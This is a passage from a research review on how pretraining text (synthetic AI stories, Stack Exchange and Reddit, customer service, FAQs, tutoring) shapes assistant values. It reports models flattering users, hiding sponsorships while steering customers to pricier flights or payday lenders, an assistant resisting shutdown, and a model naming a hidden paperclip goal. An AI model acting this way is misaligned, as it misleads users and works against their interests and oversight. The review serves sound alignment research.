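Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These were far less effective than the synthetic documents. The novels had less in common with the test questions, and most of their text was plot and setting. *Story Imprinting* showed that habits can transfer from stories, even ones with only human characters, but each story was short and repeated the same simple habit.

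Such effects may not always survive further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the advantage disappeared. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, so format alone doesn't explain the original gap. Tice and colleagues used far more text and trained all the model's weights, which may be why their effect survived millions of conversations.

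Tice and colleagues used modest post-training in these experiments. They didn't test the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and they trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive.

### A new speaker in the pretraining data

The method in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is meant to replace the "patchwork" of values that a model inherits from many speakers. It puts one consistent speaker into pretraining and later turns that speaker into the Assistant.

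The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the speaker to follow, and chose about 10% of their pretraining documents, with tokens split equally between harmful and harmless documents. A language model then inserted a short first-person reflection into each chosen document, applying the constitution to the preceding text. The reflections average 53 tokens, so they add only about 0.55% to the data. A marker before each one shows that the speaker has changed.

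The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version trained without the reflections, one trained with them from the start, and one trained with them only in the last stage of pretraining. All three then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations. The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the conversations had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can still get the drug.

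The version with reflections from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the one without them. Adding the reflections only at the end did not improve results on this test, although it made the model at least as resistant to attempts to trick it into harmful answers. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, starting early was only about 4 points better than starting late.

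This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues' result for late training. The results may differ because their late documents covered the same situations as the test, while the reflections didn't. Adding text late in training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar cases, but it may have to be added early to help with unfamiliar ones. Nobody has compared both kinds of text on both tests.

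Models trained without early reflections also ranked learning and creativity as their top values, while those trained with them ranked truthfulness and justice first. Since post-training was identical, the difference must come from pretraining. But the experiment doesn't test the patchwork idea, because the researchers didn't trace learning and creativity to any group of writers. Finding out whether those values came from tutorials or hobby forums, for example, would require training a model without them.

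In the smaller models, third-person reflections did little to improve answers to questions about the constitution, so it mattered that the speaker expressed the values as its own. The effect on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with example conversations in the same speaker's voice, and it was largely absent when post-training used ordinary answers. The researchers conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, but this is too general a claim because their models had only one short round of post-training and no reinforcement learning.

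### A character with no original

In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) offers an argument for why writing about AI might matter so much. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, a reader's commentary on the essay, developers asked the first assistants to predict the words of a helpful AI when no such AI existed in the training data. System prompts and training for helpfulness settled only part of the character. People then wrote about the resulting chatbots, that writing entered the next round of training data, and later models used it to fill in the rest of the character.

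In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist says that most, and perhaps all, of the noticeable traits of current assistants came either from early human decisions or from models filling in details that nobody had specified. Human helpers could supply some of those details but not all, because someone who answers questions on Stack Exchange has no views on what it is like to run as a thousand copies.

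A model can learn a character from descriptions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training had included no German replies. If a model can learn to act on one invented fact, it could presumably learn how ChatGPT behaves from millions of pages about ChatGPT.

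The main objection is that post-training outweighs what models learn from writing by and about AI systems. *Jan's Shortform* argues that large amounts of reinforcement learning build new mechanisms, so a post-trained model does more than predict what a helpful AI would say. In a reply to *the void*, the user evhub imagines a model that can adopt only a good or a bad persona. In that case, evhub argues, discussion of AI risk in pretraining might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits or so" (each bit doubles the odds), while post-training applies vastly more pressure.

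Tice and colleagues' figures make it possible to check this, at least roughly. (The calculation is this author's own.) Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AIs cut bad choices on the matching questions from 45% to 9%, which is a shift of

$$\log_2 \frac{0.45/0.55}{0.09/0.91} \approx 3.0 \text{ bits}.$$

After post-training, with the prompt asking for good behaviour, the two models made bad choices 34% and 9% of the time:

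$$\log_2 \frac{0.34/0.66}{0.09/0.91} \approx 2.4 \text{ bits}.$$

So evhub's estimate of the effect of pretraining was about right, but post-training didn't outweigh that effect. For the model with ordinary data, post-training and the prompt together lowered the probability from 45% to 34%, a shift of only about 0.7 bits in the odds. This test favors pretraining, because the post-training data mostly concerned misuse by users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. How often a model picks an option also isn't the same as the weight of a persona. A leading developer's post-training could still produce the result evhub expects.

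The argument in *the void* also leaves a need for examples of human helpers. The first assistants had no AI to imitate, yet Askell and colleagues' base models could already explain how to cook spaghetti and comfort someone, which they must have learned largely from people. The older models leaned on writing about AI for questions about themselves. For example, science fiction ranked as the most influential text when an assistant refused to be shut down. Those models probably learned most of their manner from human writing and much of what they said about being an AI from writing about AI.

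That division is harder to defend for newer models, whose training data also contains ordinary chatbot answers about spaghetti. Another reply to *the void* warns that comparing base models with their post-trained versions becomes confusing once the training data extends past about late 2023. To separate the sources, researchers would have to filter by author instead of topic, removing text chatbots wrote and keeping text people wrote about them.

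Finished assistants still show traces of both sources. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

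## The values in question-and-answer forums

If forum answers helped teach models to explain things to strangers, they may also have taught models what forum users consider good answers and acceptable manners. Many of these standards appear in forum rules, and users enforce them publicly by voting.

### What the sites reward

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. The largest is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. Anyone can answer a question, and other users vote each answer up or down. Upvotes earn the writer reputation points, which bring powers such as voting to close questions. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. Users close questions that are too vague or that duplicate an earlier one, and they link duplicates to the old answers. The sites discourage greetings and thanks. The first reason listed on the label of the downvote button for questions is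 a lack of research effort.

The forums' rules imply that an answer should be correct and short, and that it should help everyone who later finds the page through a search. Volunteers write answers for free, and in return they expect the asker to have already tried to solve the problem. They consider a question that shows no effort rude because it wastes their time.

Other sites reward different things. Quora long required real names and shows writers' credentials beside their answers, which probably favours authority and good personal stories. On Reddit, each board sets its own rules. In r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", and the comment with the most votes decides the verdict. Candour matters more than correctness there because nobody can look up the right answer.

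### The asker is the polite one

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) measured how politely people treat each other on Stack Exchange and among Wikipedia's editors. The researchers collected 373,519 requests from Stack Exchange comments and 35,661 from Wikipedia editors' talk pages. Five people in the United States rated each of nearly 11,000 two-sentence requests from this collection. They imagined receiving the request by email from a co-worker and marked its politeness on a slider.

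The researchers then trained a classifier on the ratings, using individual words and politeness markers such as thanks, apologies and hedges. It could tell the most polite quarter of Stack Exchange requests from the least polite quarter 78% of the time, compared with 81% for a new group of raters. They used it to score all the other requests from 0 to 1.

On Stack Overflow, requests from the person who asked the question averaged 0.65 for politeness, and requests from other users averaged 0.52. Reputation made much less difference, with high-reputation askers scoring 0.64 and low-reputation askers 0.68. On Wikipedia, editors who later won election as administrators had been more polite (0.46) than candidates who lost (0.37). After the elections, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite.

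Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues attribute these differences to power, arguing that people who need something are courteous and people with status don't have to be. The Wikipedia elections are the best evidence because the same people's politeness changed after they gained or failed to gain power. On Stack Overflow the kind of request may also matter, since answerers often have to ask for details the asker left out.

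The study covers requests in comments, not answers, so it can't show how courteous answers are. But it suggests that an assistant does the answerer's job with manners closer to the asker's. A model that copied only the people who answer questions on Stack Overflow would have learned from the less polite group.

### Who left

People now ask very few questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database:

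| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

The monthly count of new questions had already fallen by 47% when ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain the first part of the decline. *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, blames strict moderation and reports that users closed or voted down nearly half of new users' questions. It doesn't explain how that share was measured. Questions may also have declined because a site that closes duplicates needs fewer new ones as its archive grows.

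Experts are also leaving, according to research described in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026). A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) replies that the knowledge hasn't disappeared, but that people have changed how they access it.

Stack Overflow's archive matters more for language models than its current traffic. It holds over 24 million questions, nearly all from before 2023, so even the newest models learn the site's manners from the years when it was busy and strict. The archive also over-represents people who stayed, because a regular may have written thousands of posts, while a beginner who left after one closed question wrote only one.

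### Turning votes into training data

Forum votes also give developers a record of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning for assistants usually needs a preference model, also called a reward model. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, but forum users have already compared millions of them by voting. Askell and colleagues therefore trained preference models first on votes, then on much smaller sets of comparisons for particular tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries.

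They gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

$$s = \text{round}(\log_2(1 + u)) + a,$$

where $u$ is the number of upvotes and $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. They then paired two answers to the same question that had different scores.

Suppose a question has three answers. The first has 7 upvotes and scores 3. The second has 6 upvotes and also scores 3, because the formula rounds 2.81 up, so these two can't form a pair. The third has 5 upvotes, but the asker accepted it, so it scores 4, higher than both. Acceptance adds 1 to the score, which is roughly equivalent to doubling the votes, so it determines which answer scores higher only when the vote counts are fairly close.

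The preference model learns to give each answer a number $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A lead of 2, for example, means an 88% chance of being the preferred answer.

Askell and colleagues made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. They made another 1.1 million from Reddit by pairing comment threads that differed only in the last comment and counting the one with more upvotes as better. The Reddit boards included r/explainlikeimfive, r/AskHistorians and r/relationship_advice. They left out r/AmITheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored passage counted as better.

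Training on forum votes helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn the later tasks from few examples, even though those tasks had little in common with forums. Rough judgments were more useful than exact rankings. When the researchers replaced "A is better than B" with separate judgments that A is good and B is bad, accuracy on the later tasks was about 5 percentage points higher with 500 comparisons. They suspect that a model trained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. If so, forum votes can help a model tell good writing from bad but are a poor guide to finer preferences.

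In the same project, the team trained models to behave as if the 14 written dialogues were always in the prompt. Half of the text for this training came from Stack Exchange, with the label "Assistant" before each answer, as if the assistant had written it.

Later researchers have often used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit boards on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each comparison has a post and two direct replies. One reply counts as preferred only if it is newer and has the higher score. For example, if a reply from noon has 50 points and one from three o'clock has 80, the later reply is preferred. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be unusable. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the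 reason, which is that the earlier reply might have scored higher simply because it was visible for longer.

Some methods also use the gap between two answers' scores. *VPO* (2024) uses the scores in training, so 300 points against 10 counts as a clearer preference than 12 against 10.

Correcting for time doesn't remove other biases in votes. Zhou and colleagues found that jokes and sarcasm do well on Reddit. Readers can also see that an answer is long and tidy more easily than they can tell whether it works. Askell and colleagues found that a preference model trained only to predict which answer had won eventually did worse on later tasks than a model that had never seen the votes. They think it had learned shortcuts such as length. Also training it to predict the better answer's text solved the problem.

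### How assistants give advice

If assistants had taken their manner from forums, they should give advice roughly as forum users do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from eight post-trained models with human answers to the same 3,027 requests for personal advice. Many of the human answers were top-voted replies on Reddit, and some came from professional advice columnists. Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them too much, and the paper's test, ELEPHANT, measures how far an answer protects the asker's self-image. GPT-4o scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

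| What the answer does | Human answers | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts or reassures the asker | 22% | 76% |
| Uses hedged, indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 60% | 90% |

In one example, someone whose boyfriend had started vaping felt that everything he said was a lie. The human reply began "End it." GPT-4o said it was sorry to hear about the situation and suggested open communication and professional help.

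The first row measures warmth more than agreement. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that this part of ELEPHANT also counts most replies that kindly tell the asker they were at fault, so a model could score 76% and still be honest. The result still shows that assistants are much gentler than the people who answer on forums.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts in which Reddit had blamed the writer and 2,000 in which it hadn't. Asked for a one-word verdict, the models cleared 44% of the writers Reddit had blamed and blamed 25% of those Reddit had cleared, so only part of the disagreement was leniency. GPT-4o was clearly lenient, clearing 52% of the first group and blaming 5% of the second. Gemini 1.5 Flash was harsher than Reddit, clearing 18% of the first group and blaming 47% of the second.

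The balanced set matters because ELEPHANT focuses partly on people whom Reddit judged to be at fault, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). On those posts, a model can disagree with Reddit only by being more lenient.

Newer models still go along with users too easily. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations that encouraged this. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. A forum answer is usually a single post, so forums may offer fewer examples of someone staying honest with the same person over a long private conversation. Telling the models to be factual reduced the failures, but it also made them withhold support that users deserved.

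### Bystanders and recipients

The difference may arise because forum votes come mostly from people with no stake in the problem. Unlike the person who posts about a quarrel, the strangers reading about it have no reason to want the poster to be right.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either tended to endorse their actions or didn't. People who talked to the endorsing version rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

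Data from chatbot users suggest the same thing. *Social Sycophancy*, by Cheng and colleagues, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets of preferences about chatbot answers. The preferred answers were more comforting and more indirect than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the question's assumptions or to suggest only ways to cope.

Reddit's votes show much less of a preference for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a direction for sycophancy in the activations of three open models and used it to score about 1,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset. The comment that Reddit preferred scored as more sycophantic in only 52% to 53% of pairs. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected comments was also about two to four times smaller than in the developers' own preference data.

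The direction may also measure other things. For two of the three models, the training set with the highest sycophancy score consisted of school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues point out that high-scoring texts tend to contain cheerful words and named people such as "Mr. Johnson", both of which are common in word problems. The comparison within Reddit is safer than one between Reddit and other sources, because both comments in a pair are human replies to the same post.

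### Base models on the same questions

Yang and colleagues also ran ELEPHANT on the base versions of their three models and at each later stage of training. This comparison is the most useful one here because it separates what the models learned in pretraining from what developers added. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the three models on the open advice questions.

| Source of the answers | Comforting | Indirect | Accepts the assumptions |
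|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 19% | 63% |
| Base models, all answers | 22–30% | 20–35% | 80–86% |
| Base models, coherent answers only | 37–47% | 37–59% | 91–94% |
| After training on example answers | 65–84% | 87–90% | 90–96% |
| Finished models | 61–89% | 87–94% | 82–96% |

The base models' coherent answers were comforting about twice as often as the human ones. All of the models' answers together look almost as blunt as people's, but more than half were incoherent or didn't address the asker's situation. Some only repeated text, which can't be comforting, so the coherent answers are the fairer comparison. GPT-4o-mini judged coherence, and it could have exaggerated the difference if it was more likely to rate kind answers as coherent.

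A base model is therefore already gentler than these human advisers, and training on example answers makes it much gentler still. That stage had a far larger effect than the preference training that followed, which most researchers had blamed. However, stronger chatbots that had been trained on preferences wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so the new models may have learned chatbot users' tastes from them.

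The pattern is different in the last column, where base models already accepted the question's assumptions more often than people did. Forum regulars are known for telling people that they are asking the wrong question, but the base models rarely did this. The prompt's plain layout, with the labels "Question" and "Answer", may be the reason. It resembles an FAQ page, where the same person usually writes both parts and an objection is unlikely. Small models may also fail to detect wrong assumptions. Repeating the test in the layout of a Reddit thread would help to separate these explanations.

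### What forums could have taught

Forums are a plausible source of an assistant's habit of working through a stranger's particular problem without expecting anything in return, but a poor source of its comforting tone. Stack Exchange's rules call for removing pleasantries, and Reddit's top advice is much blunter than an assistant's. The base models could have picked up their moderate warmth from other sources, such as professional advice pages or chatbot text in recent web data.

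Models may also have learned some prejudices from forums. Cheng and colleagues found that the eight models were better at spotting when the writer was at fault if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to wrongly excuse the writer if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Reddit's verdicts lean the same way, but less strongly. The same ideas about men and women also appear in novels and newspapers, so the forum may not be the source.

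The evidence on correctness is harder to interpret. Someone who cares most about being right should keep a correct answer under pressure. When Yang and colleagues challenged correct answers to mathematics and medical questions, the base models switched to a wrong answer 59% to 78% of the time, and the finished models 43% to 68%. The base models' switching may be weak evidence that they lack a forum expert's commitment to correctness, because in half of these challenges their prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer", which implies that the answer should change.

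Even where assistants behave like good forum users, their developers may have chosen the behaviour independently. Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness includes being concise, asking for missing details and redirecting ill-informed questions, such as how to build a website in assembly language. Stack Overflow moderators would approve of all three, but an assistant trained to meet that definition would show these habits even if its training data contained no forum posts.

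Impatience would be a better trait to test for, since no developer wants it. Researchers could give a base model two versions of the same programming question, one with the asker's failed attempt and one with no sign of effort, and have people rate the replies for courtesy. They would format both versions as a Stack Exchange page, then repeat the test with a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant. If the model were curt about the no-effort question only on the Stack Exchange page, it would have learned curtness as part of how forums work. If it were also curt as the assistant, it would have brought the forum's values into that role along with the forum's answers.

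## The values in customer service, FAQs and teaching

Forum volunteers answer the questions they think are worth answering, while support agents, help-page writers, teachers and professional advisers answer because it's their job. Someone other than the person asking often pays these professionals, which affects what they count as a good answer.

### Paid to be pleasant

In *The managed heart* (2012), first published in 1983, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild uses "emotional labour" to mean managing one's own feelings as part of a paid job. She watched training classes at Delta Airlines and interviewed 20 of its officials, 30 flight attendants from several airlines, and five bill collectors. She chose Delta because it demanded more friendliness than other airlines, so the book shows how far a company can take such demands rather than what is typical.

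Delta's trainers told recruits to treat the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, and to think of an unruly passenger as a child who needs attention. Recruits were also told to apologise even for passengers' own mistakes, because a frequent flyer might be worth thousands of dollars. The trainers' rule was that "the passenger isn't always right, but he's never wrong". An attendant at United recalled learning to say "I know just how you feel" about lost luggage, a late connection or a steak that had run out. A trainer described a woman who took the dessert from a man's tray as it passed her. The attendant told her, "I notice this man's dessert is on your tray", without saying that she had taken it.

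Delta judged its attendants partly by passengers' letters. It kept complaints and praise in personnel files, and supervisors used them to decide punishments and rewards. Keeping passengers content could also conflict with honesty. One attendant thought she could keep passengers from worrying much even if the plane were about to come down in the sea, and Hochschild points out that they might feel they had a right to know. The bill collectors managed their feelings too, but they sometimes showed customers distrust and anger. So how pleasant workers are depends on what the company wants from the customer.

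Real support exchanges are mostly polite. For *Touch Your Heart*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2018) collected over 1.5 million Twitter conversations between customers and 62 brands. Crowd workers rated a sample of 500 for eight tones on a scale from 0 to 3. Politeness averaged 1.8, empathy 0.32 and impoliteness 0.03, though these figures combine customers' messages with agents'. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that agents on social media most often ask for more information, less often express thanks or regret, and rarely offer compensation.

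Some of this courtesy is formulaic. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of support chats at the Chinese company Alibaba, grades human agents' empathy as mechanical, templated or tailored to the conversation. "I know just how you feel" would presumably count as templated. Courtesy is also a poor measure of help. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), which examines 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform, warns that a customer's tone can hide whether the company helped, since some quiet customers are satisfied and others are giving up.

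### Questions the organisation chose

A company usually writes both the questions and the answers on its FAQ page. The page is unsigned, and its voice is either "we" or impersonal. It succeeds if readers find what they need without phoning. The company can leave out any question it would rather not answer, such as whether a competitor's product is cheaper.

A model trained on FAQs would see hardly any examples of someone admitting ignorance, because companies choose which questions to publish. Suppose customers ask a company 100 different questions, and it has good answers to 60 of them and publishes 20 of those. Every question on the page has a confident answer, even though the company had no good answer to 40 of the questions customers asked. On a forum, by contrast, some questions get no reply and others get a guess.

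Volunteers on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, wrote many of the first FAQs because they were tired of answering the same questions from newcomers. Wettig and colleagues define the category only by its layout, so their 0.4% includes both volunteer and corporate FAQs. An assistant's even, anonymous voice resembles an FAQ's, but encyclopedias and manuals have that voice too, and no experiment has separated their effects.

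### Giving the answer and holding it back

A tutorial succeeds if the reader can finish the task. The author states the steps in order, usually without knowing who will read them. Wettig and colleagues' definition of the format requires a page to contain the actual content of the guide, so a page that only hinted at the method wouldn't count.

A tutor wants the learner to manage without help next time, so the tutor may withhold an answer. *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-One Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) describes a common five-step pattern. The tutor asks a question, the student answers, and the tutor gives brief feedback. The two then improve the answer together, and the tutor checks whether the student understands. Most of the teaching happens while they improve the answer, a step that written tutorials don't have.

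It's less clear how much explanation tutors should withhold. Chi and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from Human Tutoring*, asked tutors to stop explaining and use only prompts, such as asking what a sentence meant. Their students learned about as much as students whose tutors explained freely, so explanations were neither necessary nor harmful in that setting.

Macina and colleagues (2023), who collected tutoring dialogues for *MathDial*, found that models such as GPT-3 solved problems well but often revealed the solution too early. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested how this affects learning with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, another with a version whose prompt contained the solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers,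 and a third without AI.

| Group | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary chat gave students what they asked for and left them worse prepared. The version prompted to hold back answers mostly avoided that harm, although its students did no better than those who had practised alone. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the experiment shows that a post-trained model that gave answers by default was able to tutor, and that a prompt was enough to make it do so.

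That default could come from pretraining, since tutorials are common on the web and tutoring transcripts are rare. It could equally come from post-training, since raters usually want the answer. The most helpful comparison would be to give a base model the opening of a tutoring transcript and count how often the tutor it writes gives the solution away, but these studies don't include it.

### Advisers and their clients

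Counsellors and consultants also work for pay, but their professions have written rules about whose interests come first. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics makes the client's welfare the counsellor's primary responsibility. It also requires confidentiality and tells counsellors to suggest someone else when they aren't competent to help a client. The Institute of Management Consultants USA requires members to tell clients about anything that might influence the members' objectivity. An adviser can therefore do the job well by sending a client to someone else, which a sales department would count as a failure.

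*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a similar standard to AI developers. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, with a legal duty of loyalty to another person. On this account, training on engagement measures tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict of interest, because it gives the developer a reason of its own to shape how the assistant behaves. Training on feedback that tracks whether users benefit creates no such conflict. The conflict is a breach of loyalty even if no user is harmed, and correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove it.

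Assistants already follow parts of these codes, for example when they suggest seeing a doctor. That is weak evidence that they learned from advisers' writing, since a developer worried about lawsuits would train the same habit. Steering base models towards the Assistant produced more therapist and consultant personas, but a model can represent someone's occupation without adopting its duties. A model can't adopt confidentiality at all, because the company running it decides what to store.

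### One request, four replies

Suppose a customer is looking at a $150 blender and asks whether a rival company's $60 blender would do. She only wants to make smoothies. The replies below are invented.

| Speaker | Reply | What the reply values |
|---|---|---|
| The company's support agent | "Great question! I'm afraid I can't comment on other brands, but ours has a 1,200-watt motor and a five-year warranty. Shall I check whether it's in stock?" | The sale, the customer's goodwill, and saying nothing the company could regret |
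| Forum answerer | "Yes. I've had the $60 one for three years. It struggles with ice. This comes up every week, so try the search box." | Being right, being brief, and not wasting regulars' time |
| Tutor | "What will you put in it? Look up the power of each motor and tell me which ingredients you think would need the stronger one." | The customer's ability to make the next choice herself |
| Independent adviser | "For soft fruit, buy the cheaper one. If you'll crush ice most days, the other is worth the money. I don't earn anything from either." | The customer's interests, and openness about the adviser's own |

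The support agent's reply is the friendliest of the four and contains nothing false, but it doesn't answer the question. The tutor has a better reason for not answering, though most people who want a blender would find the reply annoying. The forum answerer and the adviser reach nearly the same conclusion, but the forum answerer starts from personal experience, while the adviser first considers what this customer needs.

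An assistant whose prompt contains no instructions from a company would probably give the adviser's answer, but in a manner closer to the support agent's. Adding such instructions tests whether it is more like the adviser or the support agent.

### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same test, run on 23 models with flights instead of blenders. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, made each model the booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. It encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

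Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Many models therefore gave some weight to what the user could afford.

The trade is bad for the customer. In one version of the test, flights cost either $1,200 to $1,500 or $500 to $700, with midpoints of $1,350 and $600. By this author's calculation from those midpoints, a customer who bought the more expensive flight would pay $750 more, and the company would earn $270 at a 20% commission, the highest Wu and colleagues tried.

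In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. This would break a consultant's professional rules, but a support agent who did it might be following the rules of the job.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models, several of them newer, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, and perhaps the request made them more likely to write a comparison instead of a sales conversation.

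The table helps only if the user knows to ask for it, and Maier and colleagues don't expect comparing prices to solve the more serious problem of models promoting payday lenders to users in financial trouble. When instructed to do this in the system prompt, the open models did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

The exact rates are uncertain. Maier and colleagues found that small choices in the test software, such as how many tokens the judging model could use, changed some results by tens of percentage points. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight less often in their test than in the original study. But both studies found that many models will put the operator's interests ahead of the user's after a mild suggestion.

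It isn't clear that they learned this from salespeople. Developers train assistants to follow the system prompt, which would be enough to explain the behaviour. The large differences between companies' models also point to post-training, since those companies presumably pretrain on much of the same web text. Neither study tested base models. The question also matters commercially, because OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

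### The customer-service voice

Bloggers sometimes complain that assistants talk like customer service agents. Some explain this with the persona selection model. They say developers wanted a character who was always cheerful, friendly and helpful and who would never embarrass the company, but didn't specify what sort of person that was. The closest match in the base model was a customer service agent.

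The main objection is that an ordinary web crawl contains very few support conversations. Hu and colleagues gathered 3.5 million tweets from public support conversations covering ten months. If the tweets average 30 tokens, they contain about 105 million tokens, roughly an eighth of the FAQ text in Wettig and colleagues' sample of 200 billion tokens. So public support conversations exist in useful numbers, although an ordinary web crawl may miss most of them.

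Companies' other writing is much more common. Product pages, organisations' news, their "about" pages, help pages and legal notices make up 18.0% of Wettig and colleagues' sample. A model could learn a corporate tone from these without training on support chats. But the DCLM-fasttext filter, which favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4, cuts their share to 4.1%. By that crude measure, assistants don't write much like corporate web pages.

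Another explanation is that assistants and flight attendants have similar manners because they were judged in similar ways. Delta rewarded attendants whose passengers wrote letters of praise, and developers reward models for answers that raters or users prefer. Either system could produce constant warmth and a reluctance to blame the customer, even if the model had never read any support dialogue. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that comforting replies became much more common when developers trained base models on example answers. But the increase also fits the bloggers' account, since the examples might have selected a service character that the base model had already learned.

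### Giving in to the customer

The rule that the customer is never wrong is easier to test than a tone of voice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied how 13 base and post-trained models from five families answered multiple-choice questions in two situations. In one, the prompt already contained a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model had answered correctly.

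They measured how firmly a model held its answer $a$ against a suggested answer $b$ by the gap

$$\text{gap} = \log P(a) - \log P(b).$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap. The model can switch to $b$ only if

$$\text{push} \ge \text{gap}.$$

Counting changed answers can make a model look more independent than it is. Suppose a model's answer leads the next-best answer by 1, and the user pushes the model toward the next-best answer by 2. The model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 4, the same push no longer changes the answer, although the user has influenced the model just as much. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger.

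Suggestions in the prompt shifted every base model's answers, and a professor's opinion shifted them more than the opinion of a stranger who was usually wrong. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of the shift wasn't deference. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when users described their beliefs and asked the model to choose a side. Base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time and finished models 92% to 94%, where 50% would be neutral. The tendency to agree with what is already in the prompt therefore comes at least partly from pretraining.

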